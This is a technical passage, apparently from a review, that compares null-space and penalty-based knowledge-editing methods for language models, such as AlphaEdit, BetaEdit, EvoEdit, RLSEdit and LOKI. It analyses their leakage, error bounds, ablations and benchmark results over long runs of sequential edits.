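The ZsRE results are harder to explain. AlphaEdit reached 84.2% and 89.1% with neither the penalty nor the recomputed projector. BetaEdit without the penalty scored zero on both models, even though it keeps the recomputed projector, which is supposed to help. If the ablation set λ₁ to zero everywhere, it may also have removed the preserved keys from the matrix that defines the projector. In that case, the ablation exaggerates the effect of the penalty, because it also removes part of the projector's protection. Alternatively, the recomputed projector may force later updates to be larger because it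 also blocks the directions of earlier edits, and these larger updates may leak more without the penalty.

The penalty was also not enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues kept it but stopped recomputing the projector, efficacy on CounterFact was again zero on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-4B. MEMIT doesn't recompute a projector either, but it reached 87.1% and 85.3% with a penalty and a history term. MEMIT's λ₁ is larger than any value in the BetaEdit sweep, and MEMIT can spread an edit over directions that BetaEdit blocks. Either difference might explain why MEMIT lasted longer.

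### Earlier compromises in continual learning

Researchers in continual learning had already tried to soften the division between blocked and free directions. Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, started from Gradient Projection Memory, which blocks all updates along the directions that earlier tasks use most. They considered this too strict, because some of the blocked directions matter much less than others. Their method multiplies the gradient along each of these directions by one minus its importance, where

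importance = (α + 1)s / (αs + s_max)

Here s is the direction's singular value, computed from the inputs rather than their second moments, and s_max is the largest singular value. The most used direction has an importance of one and stays blocked. With α = 10, a direction whose singular value is a tenth of the maximum has an importance of 0.55, so the network takes 45% of the usual step along it. As α grows, every importance approaches one and the method reduces to Gradient Projection Memory. After each task, the method adds that task's importance values to the stored ones, capping each sum at one, so the restrictions tighten over time.

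On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, average accuracy rose from 72.48% with full blocking to 76.05% with scaling, while forgetting rose from almost nothing to about one percentage point. On 20 tasks from miniImageNet, another photo dataset, accuracy rose from 60.41% to 62.83%. An agent that learned six Atari games in turn accumulated 12% more normalised reward with scaling than with full blocking. In these tests, the gains on new tasks outweighed the additional forgetting.

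Saha and Roy's scaled gradient projection relaxes the cut-off by allowing some movement along directions that the older method blocks. BetaEdit instead restricts movement along directions that AlphaEdit leaves free. Scaled gradient projection does not reduce leakage below its threshold, because gradients there pass through unchanged.

Scaling a gradient slows movement along a direction, but enough steps can still cover any distance. Adding a penalty changes where the optimum lies, so it limits the update however long the optimisation runs. Because model editors solve for the optimum in one calculation, a penalty is the natural choice for them.

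*Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* deals with truncation error more directly. It allows an update to change a layer's outputs on old inputs up to a limit, rather than requiring no change, and lowers that limit as tasks accumulate. The paper relaxes the condition because there is no exact null space and because an exact condition would leave too little freedom for the new task. According to the paper, interference from one task also makes the next estimate of the null space less accurate.

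In practice the method enforces the limit through the cut-off, not through a penalty. It keeps Adam-NSCL's relative cut-off but lowers the multiple of the smallest eigenvalue linearly from task to task. Used alone, this reduced forgetting on 25 TinyImageNet tasks from 7.69 to 5.07 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, forgetting fell only from 5.02 to 4.98 points over 10 tasks and from 7.67 to 7.36 over 20. A tighter cut-off still treats all the directions below it alike, which may be one reason for the small effect.

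### Penalties without a cut-off

If a penalty already makes the heavily used directions expensive, an editor may not need to block them. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, drop the projector and turn every constraint into a penalty. Their method is called RLSEdit, after recursive least squares, a standard way of updating a fit as new data arrive. In the notation used so far, with W as the original weights, the total change M minimises

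Σ ‖(W + M)kₜ − vₜ‖² + λ²‖M‖² + μ²‖MK₀‖²

The penalty on a direction is λ² + μ²σ for every σ. BetaEdit uses the same formula but also blocks a range of σ. In the three-direction example, with λ² = 0.01 and μ² = 10, the penalty on the first direction is 40.01, about 4,000 times the ridge term alone. The fit is 0.933 and the leakage is 0.037. Both match the results with BetaEdit's projector to three decimal places, so the projector adds almost nothing at this penalty strength.

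Wang and colleagues describe null-space editing as the limit of their method as μ goes to infinity. But when C has full rank, an infinite μ would prevent any change to the weights, just as an exact projector would.

RLSEdit is very close to MEMIT with a history term. The previous section showed that, for fixed keys and targets, history-aware MEMIT minimises the same sum without λ²‖M‖². On Qwen2.5-7B the researchers set λ to zero, which makes the two objectives identical. In that case RLSEdit adds only a faster calculation. It stores the inverse matrix and corrects it after each batch with the Woodbury identity, a formula for updating an inverse when the change has low rank. A batch of 100 edits then requires solving a 100 × 100 system instead of one with 14,336 rows. The updates ran 1.37 to 1.79 times faster than AlphaEdit's, depending on the model and batch size.

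The main test applied 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, with three random seeds:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | RLSEdit | 89.94 | 72.84 | 60.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 66.78 | 58.27 | 51.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLSEdit | 94.45 | 68.55 | 73.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 94.10 | 70.29 | 75.29 |

ROME and MEMIT scored 48% and 50% for efficacy on Llama-3-8B. A broken model would score about that if the researchers used the AlphaEdit paper's more lenient test. AlphaEdit's 66.78% is therefore a poor result, and these figures are not comparable with BetaEdit's. The MEMIT baseline probably had no history term, because adding one would have made it almost the same method as RLSEdit.

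On Llama-3-8B, RLSEdit had less leakage, lower errors on new facts and a smaller overall change in the weights than AlphaEdit and MEMIT over the 10,000 edits. Its efficacy on ZsRE was 81.20%, compared with AlphaEdit's 70.04%. Early edits failed more often than later ones. At the end of the run, 71.22% of the first 500 still worked, compared with 81.28% of the first 4,000.

Llama-3-8B's answers to one problem from HumanEval, a set of coding tests, gradually got worse as it was edited with AlphaEdit. The task is to write a function that decides whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. After 2,000 edits, the model still wrote a correct function. After 4,000, the function accepted differences equal to the threshold. After 8,000, it compared each number with itself, and after 10,000, the model's output was not code. With RLSEdit, the function was still correct after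 10,000 edits. This is a single example, but the model's scores on other tests of language, mathematics and coding followed the same trend.

Most of the advantage on Llama-3-8B seems to come from the leakage penalty. With λ = 0 and μ = 12,000, efficacy was still 87.0%, only about three points below the main setting of λ = 3 and μ = 20,000. Qwen2.5-7B did best with λ = 0, but on that model AlphaEdit had slightly better generalization and specificity without any leakage penalty. The benefit therefore depends on the model, as it did in the BetaEdit ablation.

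The reported values of μ are probably the penalty's multipliers themselves, rather than numbers to be squared. A multiplier of 20,000 would be only a third higher than MEMIT's 15,000. If μ² multiplied the same average that MEMIT uses, a μ of 20,000 would make the penalty about 27,000 times as strong as MEMIT's, and a typical edit would close less than 0.01% of its gap.

### Other ways to set the cost

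GEdit, the method in Liu and colleagues' paper on geometry-aware regularization, comes partly from the same researchers as BetaEdit. It still blocks the top directions that together hold a chosen share of the keys' total variance, such as 85%. This makes the blocking threshold relative, as in Gradient Projection Memory. Along the other directions, the penalty depends on the average key and on how much each entry of the key still varies after accounting for the blocked directions.

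GEdit also adjusts the strength of the penalty for each edit. With a fixed strength, a new key that lies mostly in rarely used directions gets an almost complete fit, while one that overlaps heavily with preserved knowledge may not change the model's answer at all. GEdit relaxes the penalty for such hard edits and tightens it for easy ones. In MEMIT, where E = kᵀC⁻¹k/λ₁, making λ₁ proportional to kᵀC⁻¹k would give every single edit the same fit. Relaxing the penalty for hard edits gives preserved knowledge the least protection from the edits that leak most for a given change. Liu and colleagues report that GEdit kept efficacy and specificity high over 10,000 edits in batches of 1, 20 and 200, and that both of its parts also improved MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

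These penalties all count every entry of a layer's output equally, whereas FisherEdit penalizes changes to each weight at a separate rate. Yang and colleagues run the original model on 1,000 MMLU questions, square the gradient of the prediction error with respect to each weight, and average the results. These averages form the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix and estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. The penalty multiplies the squared change to each weight by its estimated sensitivity and sums the products. It replaces both the projector and the term for preserved keys.

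On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FisherEdit raised specificity from AlphaEdit's 73.25% to 75.68%, and both methods had efficacy above 99%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, specificity barely changed, but generalization rose from 64.15% to 71.08%. These gains are modest. The theory behind the penalty assumes small weight changes because it approximates the harm to predictions near the original weights. Yang and colleagues compute the sensitivities once, before the first edit, so the estimates may become less accurate as the total change grows.

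## Corrections that change the projector or the protected set

BetaEdit's leakage penalty discourages changes along the directions the projector allows. An editing method can also change which directions are allowed by updating the projector as edits accumulate, choosing the preserved keys more carefully, or computing the projector from the weights instead of the keys.

### Recomputing the projector

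BetaEdit recomputes the projector P every 1,000 edits. It adds kkᵀ to λ₁C for the key k of every edit so far, decomposes the sum, and keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.02. The new projector blocks most changes to earlier edits, whereas AlphaEdit's history term only discourages them.

The cut-off ensures that, along any unit direction the new projector keeps, the squared components of all the earlier edited keys add up to less than 0.02. Choosing the direction of Pk for one of those keys shows that ‖Pk‖² is also below 0.02, so a later update can change the output on that key by at most 0.14 times the update's norm. A fixed projector gives no such limit, because it may keep most of the key. Refreshing the projector does not change the limit on leakage for the original preserved keys, because their second moments enter the sum with their originally measured values.

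Liu and colleagues tested the refresh by removing it while keeping the leakage penalty and the history term. Efficacy after 10,000 edits was:

| Projector | LLaMA3-8B, CounterFact | Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact | LLaMA3-8B, ZsRE | Qwen3-4B, ZsRE | GPT-J, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 81.4 | 0 | 0 | 90.4 |
| Recomputed every 1,000 edits | 73.2 | 78.5 | 86.0 | 96.6 | 92.1 | 92.5 |

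LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-4B broke down without the refresh. LLaMA3-8B's MMLU score after the CounterFact edits was 57.4 with the refresh and 10.0 without it. GPT-J hardly needed either the refresh or the penalty. The failure can also come late, since Qwen3-4B with a fixed projector still had an efficacy of 92.7% after 5,000 ZsRE edits.

A separate test varied the interval between refreshes over 5,000 CounterFact edits on LLaMA3-8B. With an interval of 5,000, the projector never changed during the run, and efficacy and specificity both fell almost to zero. An interval of 1,000 kept both high. Liu and colleagues recommend a moderate interval because each refresh takes a lot of computation. In LLaMA3-8B, it requires decomposing a 14,336 × 14,336 matrix for each of five layers. Between refreshes, only the history term protects the edits made since the last one, which can number nearly a thousand at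 an interval of 1,000.

They also added the recomputed projector to MEMIT, its variant PMET, and EMMET, a batched version of ROME. All three already had history terms, yet without the projector their efficacy after 10,000 CounterFact edits was zero on LLaMA3-8B, and on GPT-J it was 27.2% for MEMIT, 30.0% for PMET and zero for EMMET. With it, all three kept working through 10,000 edits on both models. This is weaker evidence for the refresh than the ablation is, because these methods had no projector before, so adding one blocked the heavily used directions of ordinary text as well as those of earlier edits. MEMIT with this projector is also the same method as BetaEdit without the ridge term, so its success is not an independent confirmation.

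### Facts that change twice

Blocking the keys of earlier edits makes those edits hard to revise. Suppose a developer updates the name of a country's president, and another president takes office 2,000 edits later. The subject is the same, so its key in the lowest edited layer is also the same. By then ‖Pk‖² is below 0.02, and with λ₂ = 10 an update to that layer can close at most 0.02/10.02, or 0.2%, of the gap. Updates to higher layers may close slightly more if earlier edits have shifted the keys there. The same problem affects a first edit to any other fact about that country, because all facts about a subject share one key.

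CounterFact and ZsRE cannot reveal this problem because, as Liu and colleagues point out, each edit in these datasets has a different subject. The researchers list repeated edits to one subject as a limitation, but they did test overlapping keys by taking each key from the last token of the prompt instead of the subject. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so these keys overlap heavily. With history terms, efficacy on LLaMA3-8B after 300 edits was 54.7% with prompt keys and 96.8% with subject keys. After 2,000 edits, it was 0% and 95.6%, respectively.

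### Removing directions one edit at a time

EvoEdit updates the projector after every batch without decomposing the full matrix again. It starts from the same approximate projector as AlphaEdit. After an edit with keys K, it does the following:

1. It computes PK, the part of the new keys that the current projector lets through.
2. It takes the SVD of PK and collects in Q the left singular vectors whose singular values exceed a threshold τ. These are the directions that the edit has just used.
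3. It replaces P with P − QQᵀ, a step called deflation.

The result is still an orthogonal projector. The columns of Q lie in the subspace that P keeps, so PQ = Q, and multiplying out (P − QQᵀ)² gives P − QQᵀ again. Lyu and colleagues drop the history term, so the next update is

Δ = R(K₁ᵀPK₁ + λ₂I)⁻¹K₁ᵀP

The matrix in brackets has one row for each edit in the batch, whereas AlphaEdit's has one for each entry in a key.

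Lyu and colleagues measured null-space drift by tracking ‖PKₚ‖_F, the size of the part of all earlier edited keys that remains after projection. Over runs of up to 10,000 edits, it became several orders of magnitude larger with AlphaEdit than with EvoEdit. This confirms that deflation works as designed, but it doesn't measure damage. With a fixed projector, each new key adds ‖Pk‖² to ‖PKₚ‖_F², so the norm has to grow, roughly as √T after T edits, even if the model retains every edit. EvoEdit removes this same quantity by construction.

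In a more informative test, Lyu and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time, then rechecked the first 100. With AlphaEdit, accuracy on those edits had fallen by 53% on the original prompts and 34% on paraphrases, compared with 2% and 7% with EvoEdit. In their main comparison, however, AlphaEdit's efficacy over 2,000 edits was 98.90%. The most likely explanation is that the main comparison applied edits in larger batches, in which case AlphaEdit's forgetting depends strongly on batch size.

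The effect on related facts varied by model. After 2,000 edits, EvoEdit's specificity on CounterFact was 71.32% on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 64.71% for AlphaEdit. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 69.99% and 67.88%. On Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Deflation removes at most one direction per edited key, so 10,000 edits could remove 10,000 of the 14,336 directions in Llama-3-8B. EvoEdit still worked on that model after 10,000 edits. GPT-2 XL has only 6,400 directions, and a long enough run of unrelated edits would reduce P to zero. Gradient Projection Memory runs out of directions in the same way. BetaEdit's refresh also removes at most one direction per edited key. Revising a fact is even harder with EvoEdit than with BetaEdit, because deflation blocks a key immediately after its first edit.

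### Speed and the comparison with LangEdit

LangEdit, which Sun and colleagues (2025) designed for multilingual editing, recomputes the null space after each edit by decomposing the second-moment matrix of all preserved and edited keys. Lyu and colleagues object that the singular values of this matrix cover such a wide range that rounding errors swamp the smallest ones, and the corresponding singular vectors no longer span the right subspace. Multiplying the keys by their transpose also squares their singular values, so a ratio of 1 to 10,000 becomes 1 to 100 million, which is more than single precision can resolve. EvoEdit avoids the squaring for edited keys by taking the SVD of PK, but its initial projector still comes from K₀K₀ᵀ.

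In a test of 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, LangEdit scored 50.25% for efficacy and 49.97% for specificity, while EvoEdit scored 99.67% and 69.99%. The test used the more lenient criterion for a successful edit, so LangEdit's scores are those of a broken model.

Rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. BetaEdit repeatedly decomposes the same kind of matrix over 10,000 edits without the models failing. LangEdit decomposes its matrix more often, but it starts from the stored matrix each time, so rounding errors in one projector do not carry over to the next. The failure may instead come from LangEdit's other settings, which suited a different task.

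EvoEdit was faster than AlphaEdit in every timing test. These are total times for 500 edits on one H100 GPU:

| Model and batch size | AlphaEdit | EvoEdit | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 1 | 1,313.6 s | 662.4 s | 1.98 |
| Llama-3-8B, 10 | 224.5 s | 142.0 s | 1.58 |
| Llama-3-8B, 100 | 22.0 s | 8.9 s | 2.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 | 3,251.3 s | 1,493.8 s | 2.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10 | 461.6 s | 169.4 s | 2.72 |
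| Qwen2.5-7B, 100 | 39.9 s | 11.3 s | 3.53 |

Lyu and colleagues give the range as 1.98 to 3.53, but the lowest figure in their results is 1.58. Updating the projector takes almost all of EvoEdit's time. For single edits to Llama-3-8B, updating P took 661.0 seconds and solving for the weight changes took 1.4 seconds. EvoEdit's peak memory use was 31.73 GB, compared with 34.79 GB for AlphaEdit and 36.87 GB for MEMIT.

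The advantage may shrink in longer runs. The paper's efficiency estimate treats P as the identity matrix minus QQᵀ, where Q has few columns, but Q gains up to one column per edit. The column count is still small relative to the 14,336 dimensions after 500 edits, but could reach most of that number after 10,000.

### EvoEdit's error bound

EvoEdit builds each projector from the one before, so an error at one step affects all later steps. Lyu and colleagues try to bound the accumulated error. Let P̃ₜ be EvoEdit's projector after t batches and Pₜ* the ideal projector, which removes every direction that the edited keys use, however slightly. At step j, let Kⱼ be the new keys, and let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of P*ⱼ₋₁Kⱼ. EvoEdit removes the directions of the first q and ignores the rest because they are below τ. Let Eⱼ = (P̃ⱼ₋₁ − P*ⱼ₋₁)Kⱼ be the error inherited from earlier steps. The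 bound is

‖P̃ₜ − Pₜ*‖₂ ≤ min{1, Σⱼ ‖Eⱼ‖₂/(σ_q − σ_q₊₁) + maxⱼ σ_q₊₁/σ₁}

with q and the singular values taken separately at each step. In words, the distance between the two projectors is at most the sum of the inherited errors, each divided by a spectral gap, plus the largest relative size of anything ignored.

The spectral gap σ_q − σ_q₊₁ is the difference between the smallest singular value that EvoEdit acts on and the largest that it leaves out. The gap matters because a small error in the keys can mix two directions with nearly equal singular values. If the two singular values are 0.011 and 0.009, the gap is 0.002, and an inherited error of 0.002 brings the bound to 1. The distance between two orthogonal projectors never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information. A spectrum that declines smoothly has no clear gap at any threshold.

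The bound also fails in a simple case. Suppose the first batch has two keys whose projections are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 0.005, and τ is 0.01. With no inherited error, the bound is 0.005. But the ideal projector removes both directions and EvoEdit's removes only the first, so the two projectors differ completely along the second and the distance between them is 1. The version in the EvoEdit paper's appendix adds up the ignored parts and divides by the smallest non-zero singular value of all the projected keys together. In this example it gives 0.005/0.005 = 1, which is correct but uninformative. It gives at least 1 whenever EvoEdit ignores anything, because no ignored singular value can be smaller than the smallest non-zero one.

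The algorithm gives a more useful limit, which is not in the paper and does not require a gap. After step j, the part of Kⱼ that the new projector lets through has no singular value above τ. Later steps only remove directions, so that part cannot grow. A later update can therefore change the output on an earlier edited key by at most τ times the update's norm, or 1% of the norm when τ = 0.01.

None of this covers the original preserved keys, K₀. Lyu and colleagues' corollary on interference between edits applies only to vectors in the span of the projected edit keys. For K₀, the proof starts from the exact projector I − K₀(K₀ᵀK₀)⁻¹K₀ᵀ. The inverse exists only if the columns of K₀ are linearly independent, which is impossible for 100,000 columns in 14,336 dimensions. In practice, EvoEdit starts from a truncated projector, with a cut-off such as 0.01, and no later step corrects that truncation.

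Deflation can make leakage on the preserved keys worse, as the three-direction example shows. The first edit's key was (0.8, 0.48, 0.36), which projected to (0, 0.48, 0.36). Deflation removes that direction and leaves only (0, −0.6, 0.8). Suppose a second edit has the key (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) and again needs to raise the output by 1.

| Projector for the second edit | Norm of the update | Change to the first edit's output | Leakage on preserved keys |
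|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.67 | 0.96 | 0.101 |
| Deflated | 5.95 | 0 | 0.360 |

The fixed projector almost doubles the change that the first edit made. The deflated projector protects the first edit completely, but projection leaves only a small part of the second key, so the update has to be much larger and leaks 3.6 times as much onto the preserved keys. A real layer has many more dimensions, so most pairs of keys will overlap much less than these two, but the conflict should grow as thousands of edits use up the free directions.

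### Choosing what to protect

Truncation is necessary only because the protected set is so large. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this observation in a different field, removing concepts from text-to-image models. For example, a developer might want a model to stop drawing Snoopy but still draw Hello Kitty. The method changes the value matrices in the model's cross-attention layers, which bring information from the prompt into the image. It maps the embedding of each unwanted concept to the output for a harmless one, such as "person" for a celebrity, and uses AlphaEdit's projector to protect a retain set of other concepts.

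When Li and colleagues enlarged the retain set, AlphaEdit's construction began to degrade images of the very concepts in it. A small set covers too little, but a large one makes truncation unavoidable. Their retain sets of 1,352 fictional characters and 1,734 artistic styles are both larger than the 768 dimensions of the text embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4, their main test model. SPEED uses three techniques to make the set smaller and more relevant:

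- Influence-based prior filtering first computes the update that would erase the unwanted concepts with no protection at all. It measures how much this update would change the output for each retained concept and keeps only the concepts with an above-average change.
- Directed prior augmentation adds ten slightly altered copies of each remaining concept. The alterations follow the directions that W shrinks most, so the copies keep nearly the same meaning. Li and colleagues allow only one such direction, so all the copies together take up at most one extra dimension.
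- Invariant equality constraints require exactly zero change for two embeddings that the model uses whatever the prompt: the marker that opens every prompt and the embedding of an empty prompt.

An ablation on erasing Van Gogh's style added the equality constraints, filtering and augmentation one at a time. It used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares images from before and after the edit and is lower when they are more alike. For four other artists, the average FID was 50.43 with AlphaEdit's objective, 48.17 with the equality constraints, 38.02 with filtering added, and 29.35 with augmentation as well. Van Gogh's style also became less recognisable, so weaker editing does not explain the improvement. Filtering gave the largest gain, which supports the claim that protecting too many concepts had been harmful.

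The largest test erased 100 celebrities and retained another 100. A face detector recognised 90.18% of the first group and 89.66% of the second before any editing.

| Method | Erased celebrities still recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 5.87% | 85.54% | 5.0 s |
| MACE (fine-tuning) | 4.80% | 80.20% | 1,736 s |
| UCE (penalty, no projector) | 0.00% | 20.92% | 2.1 s |

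UCE minimises an objective like MEMIT's, and it erased more but preserved far less. The comparison was not made at equal fit, so it does not contradict the earlier result that a penalty can leak less than a projector. It also provides little evidence about truncation, because one hundred retained concepts leave an exact null space of at least 668 dimensions without any filtering.

SPEED also still uses cut-offs. It treats singular values below 0.1 as zero when erasing a few concepts, and those below 0.0001 as zero when erasing the celebrities. Its filter predicts damage from an unprotected update that the editor never applies. But projection pushes the real update into other directions, where it may affect concepts that the filter removed.

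The idea would be difficult to apply to language models. The filter depends on the concepts to be erased, so an editor who receives facts one after another would have to filter the protected set again for each fact. SPEED also starts from a list of concepts worth keeping, and language model editors have no such list.

### Using the null space of the weights

LOKI, by Eskandar and colleagues, computes the projector from W itself rather than from preserved keys, which avoids the problem of sampling knowledge. In Llama-3-8B, W has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so it maps at least 10,240 independent directions to zero. This null space is exact and requires no cut-off. LOKI picks a few layers for each edit, uses 1,000 to 3,000 of these directions, and fits the new fact by gradient descent with a limit on the size of the update.

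The argument for this choice is based on how gradient descent forms W. Each training step adds a multiple of gkᵀ to W, where k is a key and g is a gradient. If W started at zero, it is a sum of such terms, so any direction orthogonal to every training key must be in its null space. Eskandar and colleagues also assume that the keys stayed roughly the same during training, which they call a strong assumption. Real training also starts from random weights, and optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry of the gradient separately, so their steps no longer have the form gkᵀ.

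Even if every assumption held, the theorem would be the converse of what protection requires. Also, if the training keys span all 14,336 dimensions, as the preserved keys usually do, no direction is unused and the theorem gives no information about W.

In the first two-dimensional example, one preserved key is (2, 0), and W = (1, 1) maps the direction (1, −1) to zero. LOKI would therefore allow the update (1, −1), but the key has a nonzero component along that direction, so the update changes the output on that key from 2 to 4.

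Eskandar and colleagues measured how close the null space of W is to AlphaEdit's approximate null space of the keys. They used the Grassmannian distance, which combines the angles between two subspaces and is zero if one contains the other. In layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B, the distance ranged from 2.40 to 3.19, compared with 3.69 to 5.01 for random subspaces of the same size. The null space of W therefore overlaps with the heavily used directions less than a random subspace would, but there is still some overlap.

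LOKI's projector clearly helps. In a test that edited fixed layers of Llama-3-8B and used no other part of LOKI, 85% of unrelated answers stayed the same after 1,000 ZsRE edits with the projector, compared with 20% without it. But the projector also confines each update to 1,000 of 14,336 directions, and Eskandar and colleagues note that low-rank updates tend to interfere less. They did not try 1,000 random directions, so the test cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the null space of W.

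The comparison with AlphaEdit is also mixed. After the same 1,000 edits, LOKI preserved 88% of unrelated answers and AlphaEdit 65%. When AlphaEdit used LOKI's choice of layers, it preserved 78%, so the choice of layers accounts for over half of the difference. But on a dataset of recent entities, LOKI left 81% of unrelated outputs unchanged after 75 edits to GPT-J, compared with 97% for AlphaEdit. One would expect this if LOKI's updates leak more than AlphaEdit's but AlphaEdit breaks down sooner in some long runs. Eskandar and colleagues did not test more than 1,000 edits.

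LOKI's main practical advantage is that it needs no preparation. Collecting key statistics for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B took an estimated 25 hours on an H200 GPU. But AlphaEdit edits only five of those layers, which account for a little over two hours of that time. Over 10,000 edits, this adds less than a second per edit. A single edit takes 17.6 seconds with LOKI and 20.2 seconds with AlphaEdit.

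### Protection, remaining error and cost

| Method | What it protects | Error that remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaEdit's refresh | Preserved keys, and all edits up to the last refresh | Changes along directions below the cut-off; only a penalty protects newer edits | A full decomposition per layer every 1,000 edits; up to one direction per edit |
| EvoEdit | Preserved keys, and every earlier edit | The original truncation on preserved keys | A small decomposition per batch; up to one direction per edit |
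| SPEED | The concepts that an edit would affect most | Damage to concepts that the filter removed; some truncation | New filtering for each set of edits |
| LOKI | Directions that the weights already respond to | Leakage wherever keys use the null space of W | A decomposition of the weights for each edit; no stored keys |

Only BetaEdit reduces leakage from the original truncation, and it does so through its penalty, not its refresh. EvoEdit could include the same penalty, but its update formula would become more complicated. BetaEdit also has an advantage for a developer who expects facts to change repeatedly, because its matrix is a sum with one term per edit. The developer could subtract the term for an outdated fact before the next refresh and make that key editable again. EvoEdit keeps only the deflated projector, and a direction it removed for one fact may by then be protecting others.

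## Whether leakage explains the collapse of heavily edited models

After enough edits, many models lose both the edited facts and their general abilities. Liu and colleagues attribute this collapse to leakage. They argue that projected edits leak, that the leaks accumulate, that accumulated leakage ruins general ability, and that reducing the leakage prevents this. There is good evidence for the first two claims, since AlphaEdit's measured leakage on LLaMA3-8B kept growing over 2,000 edits. It is harder to establish that the leakage ruins general ability.

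Leakage, in the broad sense, almost certainly contributes to the collapse. Editing changes only a few weight matrices, so a model can lose its general abilities only if those matrices return different outputs on ordinary text, and leakage is the size of that difference. But this is also true of ROME and MEMIT, which have no projector. The case for BetaEdit depends on the narrower claim that treating small eigenvalues as zero lets through enough leakage to ruin the model. The main cause could instead be something that makes the updates themselves too large, such as interference between edits.

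### What a broken model scores

On CounterFact, an efficacy score near 50% or near 0% can mean total failure, depending on the test. Fang and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues, and Suresh and Hariharan use the more lenient test, which only requires the model to rate the new object as more likely than the old one. A model that produces noise passes this test about half the time. It almost never passes the test that Liu and colleagues use, which requires the new object to be the model's top answer.

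ZsRE scores are easier to compare. Unedited LLaMA3-8B scores 37.0% in the reproduction study, 37.8% in the BetaEdit paper and 36.8% in Ma and colleagues' work, so all three probably use nearly the same test.

A broken model also produces recognisable general-ability scores. Liu and colleagues report MMLU as a macro-averaged F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for each answer option. A model that always picks the same one of four equally common options scores 0.4 for that option and zero for the others, so its average is 0.10, or 10.0 as a percentage. This is the MMLU score that recurs for collapsed models in the BetaEdit paper. On a task with two equally common answers, the same behaviour gives 0.33.

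A model can score high on efficacy after losing most of its other abilities, because the lenient test only requires it to rank two objects correctly. In the reproduction, AlphaEdit's efficacy on LLaMA3.2-3B was 97.5% after 2,000 CounterFact edits, but the model's MMLU score had fallen from 0.54 to 0.09.

Batch size also differs. Fang and colleagues edit 100 facts at a time, so 2,000 edits require 20 updates. Liu and colleagues edit one fact at a time, so 2,000 edits require 2,000 updates, and the editor computes every target after the first on a model that earlier updates may have already damaged.

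### Long runs in batches of 100

Fang and colleagues reported efficacy of 98.9% on LLaMA3-8B, 99.5% on GPT-2 XL and 99.8% on GPT-J after 2,000 CounterFact edits. They also tested general ability up to 3,000 edits, and scores stayed largely stable. Suresh and Hariharan ran the released code and got efficacy, generalization and specificity within about one percentage point of the original results on all three models.

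Those scores already reflect some damage. In the reproduction, specificity on LLaMA3-8B fell from 89.5% before editing to 69.0% after 2,000 edits, about halfway to the 50% that a broken model would score. The edited models also often generated incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of this to a caching fault in the code, but replacing the faulty function did not eliminate the problem. They could not determine whether the remaining incoherence came from another fault or from the editing itself.

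They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table below includes BoolQ, which tests yes/no reading comprehension, and XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

| Edits | LLaMA3-8B efficacy | LLaMA3-8B MMLU | LLaMA3-8B BoolQ | LLaMA3-8B XSTest | GPT-J efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 15.7 |
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 99.8 |
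| 5,000 | 49.0 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 48.3 |
| 6,000 | not tested | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 | not tested |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 97.8 |

LLaMA3-8B's general abilities declined slowly until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Its XSTest score of 0.33 suggests that the model either refused every request or refused none. A slow decline followed by sudden failure would be expected if small disturbances from leakage accumulated until later layers could no longer compensate for them. Disturbances from interference between edits would produce much the same pattern.

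The efficacy scores at 5,000 edits do not fit this pattern. All four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested scored between 48% and 50%, as a completely broken model would, yet LLaMA3-8B still had an MMLU score of 0.52 and its original XSTest score. GPT-J's general scores do not dip at 5,000 edits either, and its efficacy was back to 97.8% at 10,000 edits. The reported standard errors imply that the 97.8% covers all 10,000 facts, so at most 217 can have failed. If those 10,000 include the first 5,000 facts, at least 95.7% of the first 5,000 worked at the end of the run, compared with 48.3% at 5,000 edits. Thousands of later edits to other subjects would have had to repair the facts that had failed.

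Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J really recovered or the evaluation was at fault, but a faulty test at 5,000 edits seems much more likely. Neither the low efficacy at 5,000 edits nor the apparent recovery is therefore good evidence for or against cumulative leakage. The steady loss of general ability on LLaMA3-8B is more convincing because Suresh and Hariharan measured it every 1,000 edits on several tasks.

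Lyu and colleagues also applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 66.8%, close to the reproduction's 69.4%, while EvoEdit's was 98.3%. The RLSEdit paper reports the same AlphaEdit scores to two decimal places, so its baseline is probably not an independent run. Specificity was 51.8% with AlphaEdit, almost at chance, and 63.9% with EvoEdit. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 94.0% efficacy but only 38.2% specificity, another sign that a model can retain its edits while losing related facts.

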